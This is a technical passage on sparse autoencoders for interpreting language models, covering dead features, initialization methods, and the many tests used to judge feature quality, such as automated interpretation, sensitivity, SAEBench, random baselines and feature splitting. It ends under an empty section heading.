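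At the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, preserving the model's predictions also takes far fewer dimensions for the attention output than for the MLP output or the residual stream. Wang and colleagues kept only the strongest principal components of each activation and measured how much of the increase in prediction loss from zeroing the activation this avoided. Avoiding 99% of the increase took 39% of the dimensions for the attention output, 95% for the MLP output and 97% for the residual stream.

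Each attention head can write to only a small part of the residual stream. Together, the heads have just enough dimensions to fill the stream, so any overlap between them leaves part of it unfilled. The conference abstract of *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* attributes the low rank of attention outputs to this overlap. The final linear map, which determines where each head writes, shrinks the weakest directions further.

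The pattern has exceptions. On computer code, the residual stream in the middle of Qwen3-8B had an effective rank of 49%, lower than the attention output's 59%. In Qwen3-4B, on ordinary English text, the figures were 39% and 44%. Effective rank therefore depends on the model and the text as well as the site.

### Dead features by site and layer

He, Shu and colleagues (2024) released *Llama Scope*, a set of 256 SAEs covering every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 33,000 or 131,000 features and k = 50. They used no auxiliary loss because dead features were "rarely an issue". They aimed for about 10% of features to stay inactive on 100,000 tokens. They also published activation rates for the residual stream at three layers.

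Wang and colleagues later tested the narrower SAEs on 10 million tokens at three sites in every layer. Dead features were concentrated in the attention outputs of all 32 layers and the MLP outputs of the last two. These activations also had the lowest effective rank. He and colleagues had considered dead features rare, and Wang and colleagues probably found the problem because they looked beyond the residual stream. Their larger sample cannot be the reason, since testing on more tokens gives each feature more chances to activate.

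Wang and colleagues then trained new TopK SAEs of several widths and sparsities at three layers. The table shows the share of dead features in the narrowest and widest SAEs.

| Site and layer | Effective rank (of 4,096) | 16,384 features, k = 32 | 65,536 features, k = 32 | 16,384 features, k = 128 | 65,536 features, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 7 | 2,351 | 85% | 94% | 50% | 65% |
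| Attention, layer 15 | 2,506 | 69% | 87% | 15% | 37% |
| Attention, layer 23 | 2,654 | 58% | 79% | 22% | 53% |
| Residual, layer 7 | 3,664 | 1.6% | 17% | 0% | 0.02% |
| Residual, layer 15 | 3,611 | 27% | 61% | 0.07% | 0.4% |
| Residual, layer 23 | 3,634 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.07% |

Dictionaries trained on attention outputs had far more dead features than those trained on the residual stream at the same layer and settings. Widening the attention dictionaries also added relatively few living features when k was small. At layer 7 with k = 32, quadrupling the width increased the number of living features only about 1.6 times, from roughly 2,500 to 3,900.

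Effective rank does not explain all of the variation in the share of dead features. The three residual-stream layers have nearly the same effective rank, but in the widest SAEs with k = 32, the share ranged from 1.4% at layer 23 to 61% at layer 15. Raising k to 128 reduced layer 15's share to 0.4%. Among the attention outputs, layer 23 has a higher effective rank than layer 15 but more dead features at k = 128. The share of dead features also did not rise or fall consistently with depth at both sites.

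The training schedule also matters. He et al. started with k at 4,096 and reduced it to 50 over the first 10% of training. On the residual stream at layer 15, this kept almost all features active throughout training. Without it, many features did not begin to activate until about a third of the way through. Wang et al. kept k fixed, which may be one reason their sparsest SAEs at that layer had many dead features.

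### Active Subspace Initialization

Active Subspace Initialization (ASI) changes where features start and leaves the activations as they are. Wang and colleagues apply it as follows:

1. Take a sample of activations, subtract the mean and compute the principal components.
2. Keep the strongest components, usually 768 of 4,096, as the columns of a matrix V.
3. Draw random decoder directions and project them onto the space spanned by those components: W_dec ← V Vᵀ W_dec.
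4. Set each encoder row equal to its decoder direction: W_enc ← W_decᵀ.

The weights can then move in any direction, and training takes no more compute than before. The benefit comes from starting the features in better directions. On average, a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has only 19% of its squared length in a given 768-dimensional space. A single feature with unit direction d can lower the squared error on an activation x by at most (x·d)². If x lies entirely within the chosen space, this maximum is on average 5.3 times as large for a feature that starts in that space as for one that starts in a random direction.

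ASI reduced the average number of dead features from about 16,000 to 4 in attention-output SAEs with 32,768 features and k = 50 at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. Anywhere from 256 to 2,048 components worked well. Initializing the features in a random subspace produced worse SAEs than ordinary initialization, so the choice of directions matters as well as their number. ASI made little difference on the residual stream at the same layer.

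The method also helped with Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention layers that has its own dictionary of small heads. In the first version of *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025), the method reduced Lorsa's dead parameters from 68% to 41%.

ASI fails when training starts with many active features and gradually reduces their number, because the feature directions drift out of the chosen subspace during the early phase. It therefore does not combine well with He and colleagues' schedule. Wang and colleagues suggest training on only the strongest components until the SAE is sparse enough, then converting the weights back to the full space.

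ASI is also unsuited to Evo1. Starting the features in the top 768 components still includes the few that dominate, and Simon and colleagues found a low death rate only when they used just one or two components. With so few, all the features would start on a line or in a plane, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

### SparseAdam and a million features

At very large widths, Wang and colleagues found that ASI alone left more dead features than AuxK, so they combined it with SparseAdam. This variant of Adam leaves a feature's weights and running averages unchanged while the feature is inactive, so leftover momentum cannot push it further down.

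In SAEs with about a million features on attention outputs, ordinary TopK training left 87% of features dead, while ASI and SparseAdam together left fewer than 1%. This combination also had the lowest reconstruction error at large widths. The improvement comes from both changes together, not ASI alone. SparseAdam can prevent features from dying, but it can't revive a feature that never activates.

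### Is low rank the cause?

In 2025, Wang and colleagues called low-rank activations "a fundamental cause" of dead features. In the 2026 revision, they call them "a key factor" and describe the causal mechanism as unresolved, suggesting that it may involve the optimizer or competition between features. The more cautious wording is justified because ASI changes the features' starting directions but not the activations' rank. Its success shows that the starting directions matter, but it doesn't show that low rank alone causes dead features.

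The whitening experiment on Evo1 establishes a cause of dead features, but in activations with variance concentrated in far fewer directions. In the 2025 paper, 99% of the variance of attention outputs spanned about 60% of the directions, or roughly 2,500 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with four in Evo1. With variance spread so widely, few features should be dead at initialization. AlphaFold3, with an effective rank of 8% by the stricter measure, had only 1% of features dead at initialization after centering.

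Most of the dead features in attention-output SAEs therefore probably die during training. Features that start mostly in directions where activations vary little improve the reconstruction less, so features with better starting directions can displace them before they learn anything useful. The benefit from SparseAdam also suggests that features die during training.

A nonzero mean in the activations could also cause dead features. Wang and colleagues centred the activations to measure their rank, but their SAE formula does not subtract the mean, and its offsets start at zero. Neither team reports γ for attention outputs. Counting dead features on centred attention outputs before training would show how many are dead because of the variance alone. Partial whitening would test whether the distribution of variance across dimensions matters later in training.

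### What the revived features add

SAEs with fewer dead features did not always reconstruct activations better. The table compares attention-output SAEs with 32,768 features and k = 50 on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Layer | Method | Dead features | Normalized squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | TopK | 25,836 | 0.329 |
| 7 | TopK with AuxK | 98 | 0.298 |
| 7 | TopK with ASI | 5,308 | 0.289 |
| 15 | TopK | 16,144 | 0.334 |
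| 15 | TopK with AuxK | 55 | 0.322 |
| 15 | TopK with ASI | 4 | 0.317 |
| 23 | TopK | 15,542 | 0.213 |
| 23 | TopK with AuxK | 332 | 0.202 |
| 23 | TopK with ASI | 27 | 0.201 |

Reducing the number of dead features does not by itself improve an SAE's quality. At layer 7, the SAE with ASI had 54 times as many dead features as the one with AuxK, but a lower error. Wang and colleagues found the same at the largest widths, and for a given number of living features, AuxK had the highest error of the methods they compared. They concluded that the features AuxK revives contribute little to reconstruction. AuxK still reduced the error at layer 7 by 9%, but at layer 15 with k = 70, it revived more than 8,700 features and reduced the error by less than 1%.

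Wang and colleagues also checked whether ASI changed how clear the features were. In a blind test, they scored 50 features from an ordinary TopK SAE and 50 from one with ASI. They found a clear pattern with at most two exceptions in 30 of the ordinary features and 31 of the ASI features, and no discernible pattern in 8 of each. If these proportions hold across the dictionary, ASI roughly doubles the number of clear features at layer 15 without making the average living feature any clearer. But with samples this small, the test could easily have missed a difference of 10 or 15 percentage points.

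## How the quality of a living feature is measured

A feature that activates may still be useless, and researchers have not agreed on how to tell. Most tests check whether a feature activates on a recognisable kind of text, but few check whether it misses other text of that kind or whether the language model uses it. On several popular tests, features from untrained language models and from SAEs with partly random weights scored nearly as well as ordinary features. A count of good features is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

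### Why low reconstruction error is not enough

Gao and colleagues use an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 as a warning, and a two-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose an SAE has 360 features whose directions are one degree apart. Every activation then lies within half a degree of some feature, so a single active feature leaves an error of at most sin²(0.5°), or less than 0.01% of the activation's squared length. If the activations point in all directions, every feature is alive. But the boundaries between features depend only on where the grid starts. Turning the grid by a third of a degree would give 360 different features with the same maximum error, so we can't learn anything from them about how the activations are organised.

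The number of features needed for such a grid grows exponentially with the dimension, so no real SAE comes close to this limit. A milder form of the problem affects ordinary SAEs, because a wider dictionary has more directions available for reconstructing each token. Gao and colleagues therefore consider it unfair to compare the reconstruction errors of SAEs of different widths.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the link between reconstruction error and feature quality on artificial activations with known features. Each activation had 100 dimensions and was the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random ones. The most common direction appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. They trained four SAE designs with the correct width and L0. All four explained about 71% of the variance,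 but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

The test is probably harder than real use in one respect, because 20 active features are a lot for 100 dimensions, but it leaves out correlations between features, which would make recovery harder. Still, SAEs with nearly the same error differed about fivefold in how many true features they found. Templeton and colleagues found the training loss useful for choosing settings, because their SAEs with low loss tended to have interpretable features. However, they call it only a proxy for what they wanted.

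### Rating examples

The most direct test is to read the text that activates a feature and judge whether it has something in common. People can do this well but slowly, so their samples are small. Templeton and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, do the reading. They gave it a proposed description of the feature and asked it to rate activating passages from 0 to 3:

- 0: the description has nothing to do with the passage.
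- 1: it is only vaguely related, or relates to text far from the highlighted words.
- 2: it is loosely related to the highlighted words, or relates to text near them.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the highlighted words.

This rubric measures specificity, meaning how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active. A feature may match its description when its value is high but respond to something vaguer when its value is low, so rating only the strongest examples can overstate its specificity. The rubric also does not cover text where the feature should have activated but did not. Templeton and colleagues demonstrated the rubric on features chosen because they were easy to interpret, so those ratings do not represent a typical feature.

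### Predicting activations from an explanation

Automated interpretation turns the same idea into a prediction task. One language model reads activating examples and writes an explanation, and a model that sees only the explanation then predicts where the feature activates. Researchers use three versions of the second step, which Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe as follows:

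- In simulation, the model predicts the feature's value on every token, and the result is the correlation with the real values. This is the oldest version and the most expensive.
- In detection, the model sees a mixture of passages and picks out those that activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, every passage has some tokens marked, and the model picks out the passages where the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

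Korznikov and colleagues used a typical detection test. GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation of the feature from up to 15 of its strongest examples. A second copy of the model then used the explanation to classify 100 passages, 50 that activated the feature and 50 random ones that did not. The score is the share it classified correctly, so guessing gives about 50%.

A good feature can get a bad result if the explanation is poor or the model making the predictions makes mistakes. Good results can also mislead, because half the passages in the test activate the feature, while almost no real text does.

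### The "don't stop" error

Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation that mentioned only the word "stop" scored highly in a simulation test, although most uses of "stop" do not activate the feature.

The error can be large. Suppose that, out of a million passages, 20,000 contain "stop" but only 200 contain "don't stop" or "can't stop". The explanation "stop" flags all 200, so its recall, the share of activating passages it finds, is 100%. But it also flags 19,800 others, so its precision, the share of flagged passages that activate the feature, is 200/20,000, or 1%.

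The same explanation looks excellent on a balanced test of 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages, where its accuracy is 99%. It classifies all 50 activating passages correctly. Only about 2% of non-activating passages contain "stop", so it also classifies about 49 of those 50 correctly.

In general, let p be the share of real passages that activate the feature, r the explanation's recall and f the share of non-activating passages that it wrongly flags. Then

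balanced accuracy = (r + 1 − f) / 2

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The accuracy does not depend on p, but the precision does. With r = 100% and f = 2%, the formulas give:

| Share of passages that activate the feature | Balanced accuracy | Precision on real text |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 85% |
| 1% | 99% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 4.8% |
| 0.02% | 99% | 1.0% |
| 0.001% | 99% | 0.05% |

As the feature gets rarer, the number of false alarms stays almost the same while hits decrease. Wider dictionaries contain rarer and more specific features, so Gao and colleagues warn that this failure gets worse as SAEs grow. One remedy is to use harder non-activating passages. If all 50 of them contained "stop", accuracy would fall to 50%.

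### Measuring precision and recall directly

Estimating precision on real text requires many predictions, which takes a lot of compute when a large language model makes each one. Gao and colleagues used a method that needs less compute, Neuron to Graph, whose explanations are short token patterns instead of sentences. The method takes a passage that activates the feature and removes tokens from the start as long as the feature still activates at half its original strength or more. It then checks which of the remaining tokens it can replace with a wildcard. It builds the explanation from up to 16 activating passages and measures recall on another 16.

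The resulting explanation had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56 for one feature, but only 0.06 and 0.05 for another. The second feature may still be good, because a token pattern cannot express an idea like sarcasm. The method also gives high scores to some poor features. In an SAE with 2,048 features and k = 512, many features are active on a large share of tokens, and a pattern that matches nearly everything predicts their activations well.

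Gao and colleagues also replaced each feature's real value with the value its explanation predicted, decoded the result and measured how well GPT-2 small still predicted text. In this test, an explanation's false alarms and missed cases do damage in proportion to how much they distort the activation. The explained features preserved more of the model's performance than a simple account based on pairs of adjacent tokens.

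### Known concepts and effects on the output

Another approach starts from a concept and asks whether the dictionary has a feature for it. For each of their 61 yes-or-no tasks, Gao and colleagues fitted a one-variable classifier to every feature and kept the best:

probe loss = min over i, w and b of the average of −y ln q − (1 − y) ln(1 − q)

q = σ(w sᵢ + b)

Here y is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, sᵢ is the encoder score of feature i before TopK, and σ turns any number into a probability. A lower loss is better, and always answering 50% gives a loss of 0.69. The best features did better than the best single coordinates of the residual stream.

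Probe loss takes little compute and needs no written explanation, but it covers only concepts that somebody thought to list. Gao and colleagues call it quite noisy and say it relies on strong assumptions about which concepts are natural. Taking the best of n features also gives wide dictionaries more chances to match a concept by luck. Because the classifier uses the score before TopK, a feature could be chosen as the best match without ever activating.

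None of these tests shows whether a feature affects what the language model does. To measure that, Gao and colleagues set one active feature to zero and recorded how the model's score for every possible next token changed, at that position and later ones. If v is the list of all these changes and m is its length, they compute

(Σ|vⱼ|)² / (m Σvⱼ²)

The result is 1% if the ablation changes one output out of 100, and 100% if it changes all 100 equally. The idea is that a natural unit of the model's computation should affect only a few outputs. In SAEs on GPT-2 small, ablating a feature gave 10–14%, compared with 60% for ablating a coordinate of the residual stream and about 64% for random changes.

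The ablation-sparsity measure favours features tied to particular words. A feature for a formal tone should slightly affect thousands of words, so it would score badly. The measures can also disagree about the same SAEs. Up to a point, raising the number of active features made token-pattern explanations worse but improved both probe loss and the sparsity of ablation effects.

### Sensitivity

Sensitivity is how reliably a feature activates on new text that fits its concept. To measure it, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 activating passages for each feature and had GPT-4.1-mini write 10 similar new ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. They worked from passages rather than a written explanation of the feature because a vague explanation could make a good feature look unreliable.

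Among the features tested in a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretation. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. About 6% of the high-scoring features therefore failed to activate on at least half of the new text that should have activated them. Across all the features tested, the correlation between interpretation score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

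Low sensitivity could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote unsuitable passages. To check, human annotators compared passages with a feature's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. With 62 passages in the first group and 24 in the second, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference, but most of the failures seem to be caused by the features rather than by unsuitable passages.

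The method leaves out rare features. Tian and colleagues kept only features that activated at least 15 times in 2 million tokens, or about once in 133,000, and dropped those that often stopped activating when the passage was shortened. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled. Sensitivity also needs to be paired with a measure of specificity, because a feature that activated on every token would have perfect sensitivity.

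### SAEBench and its noise

Researchers comparing whole SAEs mostly use SAEBench, a suite that combines several of these ideas. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of SAEBench's tests. To measure their noise, Chanin ran each test five times, with different random seeds, on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 features. The last column below shows how far apart two SAEs' scores must be, with one run each, for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

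| Test | What it measures | Average result | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | How well a feature predicts attributes such as language or profession, on 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| sae-probes, 1 feature | The same idea on 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | How well a model predicts activations from an explanation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
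| RAVEL, disentanglement | Whether changing features alters one fact about a thing and leaves others alone | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | Whether deleting features removes a bias from a classifier | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | Whether deleting features harms one classifier and spares related ones | 0.094 | 0.083 |

In RAVEL, the researcher replaces the values of some features active on "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

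The last two tests in the table have worse problems than noise. When they deleted 500 features, both gave lower scores the longer an SAE had trained, as if training made it worse. On artificial data with known features, spurious correlation removal scores became negatively correlated with true quality when the test deleted many features. Chanin concludes that researchers should not use either test to judge SAEs.

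The remaining tests can distinguish very different SAEs but are less able to distinguish similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of one design, each from three random starts. Only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the variants beyond chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. A small lead for one training method on one run is therefore weak evidence that the method is better. The most reliable test of feature quality was sae-probes, probably because it uses so many datasets. Automated interpretation and RAVEL were fairly repeatable, but Chanin could not check them against known features because both need real language.

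### Features of untrained models

A repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Heap and colleagues took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers, in some versions keeping the original token embeddings. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on these models and ran the fuzzing test on 100 features sampled from each SAE.

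In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random embedding for each occurrence of a token. The fuzzing results then fell almost to chance, so the test does detect a complete lack of structure.

The likely reason is that text is already sparse before any model processes it, since most words are absent from most sentences. If a token's embedding is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of properties and D holds their directions, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can still find it. In toy experiments, random networks with a nonlinearity also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

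A feature that activates on one particular word in a random network is easy to explain, and the explanation is correct, but a high score does not show that the model learned anything. Heap and colleagues stress that their findings do not show that SAEs fail on trained models. They could also distinguish trained models from random ones with a simple measure, the entropy of the tokens on which a feature activates. This entropy is zero for a feature that activates on a single token and ln 4 for one spread evenly over four tokens. Features of random models stayed close to single tokens at every depth, while those of trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

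The overlap is also not universal. Heap and colleagues found a wider gap between trained and random models among the smallest models. They note that earlier work used automated interpretation to distinguish trained one-layer language models from random ones, and that SAEs recovered much more structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. They suggest that the useful concepts in chess may not be sparse in the input, which would give a random network less structure to pass on.

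### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. They trained three restricted versions:

- a frozen decoder, whose directions stay at their random starting values;
- a frozen encoder, so that training can change only each feature's threshold and decoder direction;
- a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

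The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, 1 feature | Probing, 5 features | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
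| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version averaged 0.88 on automated interpretation, and the fully trained one averaged 0.90. At most about 1% of features were dead in any version, so an autoencoder can also keep its features alive without learning good ones. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the standard tests is not enough evidence that features are meaningful.

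The headline comparison is weaker evidence against trained SAEs than it seems, because it uses the best restricted version for each test, and no single version matches the trained SAE on all of them. Across several layers, models and designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on RAVEL, so the test could hardly separate any SAEs there.

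The scores also depend on which part of the autoencoder is random. Automated interpretation is based only on when a feature activates, which the encoder determines. Good scores with a frozen decoder are not surprising, because the encoder can still learn. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, so the test did detect the difference when the encoder was random.

The soft-frozen decoder is not very random either, because it has plenty of room to learn. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 along a completely new direction. That is large compared with the typical cosine similarity between random directions in 2,304 dimensions, which is about 0.02. However, raising the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, which cuts that component to 0.31, reduced the RAVEL result only from 0.73 to 0.68.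 The RAVEL result therefore seems to depend little on the decoder's exact directions.

*TRAIL-UKB* (2026) made a similar comparison on a transformer that models the course of patients' diseases. Random directions left 67% of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.2% for the SAE. Simple rules also predicted the activations of the SAE's features much better than those of the random features, with a median correlation score of 0.70 against 0.22. Yet the random features did better than the SAE on some measures of how selectively a feature responds to particular contexts. A random baseline can therefore show that a test is weak without showing that the SAE learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of current tests, not of SAEs in general.

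### Features that reappear

Feature quality can also be checked without explanations by retraining the SAE from a different random start and seeing which features reappear. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if any feature in that run had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

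Gerasimov and colleagues call features stable if they reappear in at least 95% of runs and unstable if they do so in at most 5%. Removing stable features harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are less active. Stable features also did better on automated interpretation. Substrings were mentioned in 39% of the explanations of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable ones.

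Two SAEs with frozen random decoders would fail this test almost completely, because random directions in such a large space are almost never that close together. But a feature that reappears may still be unimportant, and unstable features are not necessarily noise. The unstable features of different runs lay in much the same subspace, which suggests that the SAEs had learned the same region of the activations and divided it up differently.

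### Separating real associations from chance

A researcher searching a dictionary of 32,000 features for ones related to sentiment will find many that correlate with it by chance. Enkhbayar (2025) addressed this in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* with knockoffs, a statistical method that gives each real feature an artificial counterpart. The counterparts have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but the method generates them without using the sentiment labels. A feature counts as a discovery only if it predicts the labels clearly better than its counterpart.

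Enkhbayar took the 512 most active features of an SAE on layer 3 of Pythia 70M, and 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. A classifier received all 512 features and their 512 rivals. If βⱼ is the weight it gave feature j and β̃ⱼ the weight it gave the rival, the feature's statistic is

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

For a feature with no real association, Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features below −t therefore estimates how many of those above t are there by luck. The method picks the smallest t for which

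(1 + number of features with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

This selected 129 features, a quarter of the total. The ratio stays within the limit only if at most 11 features were below −t. On average, no more than 10% of the features selected this way should be false discoveries.

Enkhbayar describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, which is too strong, because a feature for dates or French words can be real without predicting the sentiment of a film review. The method tests what each feature adds to the rest, so it can also reject a feature that carries sentiment if another feature supplies the same information. The 10% guarantee also depends on modelling the features' distribution correctly. Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, but SAE features are usually zero on most inputs.

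The paper also states that it covers only one task and one layer, that it leaves out rare features by design, and that an association with the labels does not show that the model uses the feature. Knockoffs are therefore a sound way to avoid false discoveries about a particular concept, but the 25% figure does not estimate what share of an SAE's features are good.

### Yield

Yield combines the count of alive features with a test of their quality. It is the number of features that are both alive and interpretable by a stated test:

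yield = width × share alive × share of alive features that pass

Researchers can also divide it by the width and report it as a share of the dictionary. The two versions can point in opposite directions, as in this invented case:

| | Narrow SAE | Wide SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 16,384 | 131,072 |
| Dead | 2% | 40% |
| Alive | 16,056 | 78,643 |
| Alive features that pass | 80% | 60% |
| Yield | about 12,800 | about 47,200 |
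| Yield as a share of width | 78% | 36% |

The wide SAE has 3.7 times as many good features as the narrow one, but it is eight times as wide. Its 114,688 extra features bring a net gain of about 34,300 good ones, or 30 for every 100 added. The wide SAE therefore suits someone who wants the longest list of concepts, but a feature picked at random is more likely to be good in the narrow one.

Errors in the test change the comparison. Suppose it passes 95% of the features that are really good but also 30% of those that are not. The true share of good features among the alive ones is then

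(share that pass − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30)

which gives 77% for the narrow SAE and 46% for the wide one. The yields fall to about 12,400 and 36,300. A lenient test therefore flatters the wide SAE more, because more of its features are bad and each of them has a chance of passing.

Researchers usually test a sample of features and apply the result to the whole dictionary. If 60% of 200 sampled features pass, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the yield of the wide SAE could be anywhere from about 42,000 to 52,500. The sample must also represent all the alive features. The sensitivity test, for example, could be run on only about a fifth of the sampled features, so its results can't be used to estimate the yield for the rest of the dictionary.

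## Splitting, absorption and duplicate features

An extra alive feature in a wide dictionary may represent a new concept, or it may represent a narrower version or a combination of concepts that a smaller dictionary already covered. Many of these features are easy to interpret, so they still count towards the yield. Absorption does more harm because it stops a general feature from activating on some examples of its concept. The pressure to use few features per token causes absorption, which gets worse as dictionaries widen. Narrow dictionaries instead mix related concepts in one feature.

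### Feature splitting

The narrowest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has one feature for San Francisco. The SAE with 4 million features has two, and the one with 34 million has eleven. The new features are more specific than the original, and their decoder directions are close to the original's. By contrast, the earthquake features in the two wider SAEs seem to represent a concept that the narrowest SAE has no feature for.

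Features that result from splitting can be good. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for an uppercase "L". They don't consider this a problem in itself, since both features are easy to identify and either level of detail may be more useful. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, are more critical. If a punctuation feature splits into good but narrow features for commas, full stops and question marks, the dictionary no longer has a feature for punctuation, although the language model may use that concept.

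### Stitching dictionaries together

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask tested how much of a wider dictionary is new. They used SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, and added each feature of the larger SAE to the smaller one individually. The reconstruction error should fall if the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, and rise if the smaller SAE already represents that information, because the reconstruction then includes it twice.

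They called a feature novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE.

| Features of the larger SAE | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| 657 novel features | 628 | 29 |
| 879 similar features | 281 | 598 |

One novel feature activates on "make sure". The most similar feature in the smaller SAE, with a similarity of 0.35, activates on words like "suggest" and "note". Adding all 657 novel features to the smaller SAE at once cut its error by almost 10%.

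The similar features include near copies of old features and finer versions of them. When Bussmann and Leask replaced old features with similar ones from the larger SAE, most swaps lowered L0 but raised the error. The finer versions therefore seem mainly to describe old information with fewer active features. For example, the narrowest SAE has one feature for weekdays, while an SAE with 49,152 features has one for each day and a few that cover several days. The old weekday feature's direction is close to the average of the single-day directions.

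Bussmann and Leask estimate that about 35% of the features in a larger dictionary are novel, although the share was 43% in the pair above. If 35% of a doubled dictionary is novel and every old feature has a counterpart in it, then about 70 of every 100 added features are novel, and the other 30 divide old information more finely.

These shares depend on an arbitrary threshold. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma Scope, because that was roughly where adding a feature stopped helping. The paper also compared SAEs of equal width and found that 94% of features were similar, so about 6% can look novel even when width stays the same. These dictionaries are also far smaller than those trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, where splitting may account for a different share.

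Novel features from several SAEs can also form a new dictionary. One such dictionary, with 40,214 features and a retrained decoder, reconstructed activations better than an ordinary SAE with 98,304 features. But the comparison is not fair, because these combined dictionaries use many more features per token. One with 10,485 features had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for a slightly wider ordinary SAE.

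### Whether any width gives the true units

Some researchers had hoped that a wide enough SAE would find the "true features" of a language model. Leask and colleagues call a set of such features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no feature divides into simpler ones. Novel features appear at each greater width, so the narrower dictionaries were incomplete.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether features are atomic by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features, used about four of them per direction and explained 55% of the variance of the directions. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given such a list of parts, GPT-4o-mini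 picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. The parts resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features, which suggests that wide dictionaries partly recombine what narrow ones contain.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a unique and complete set of atomic features, and that researchers should try several widths and choose the one that suits their task. When they used single features as classifiers, the best width varied by dataset.

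There is stronger evidence that narrow dictionaries are incomplete than that the features in wide dictionaries are not atomic. Einstein was a famous scientist, so the direction for Einstein should overlap with the directions for fame and science even if the language model represents him as a single unit. The 45% of variance that the meta-SAE did not explain may include information specific to each feature. A feature can therefore be good even if it can be split into parts.

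### Combined concepts

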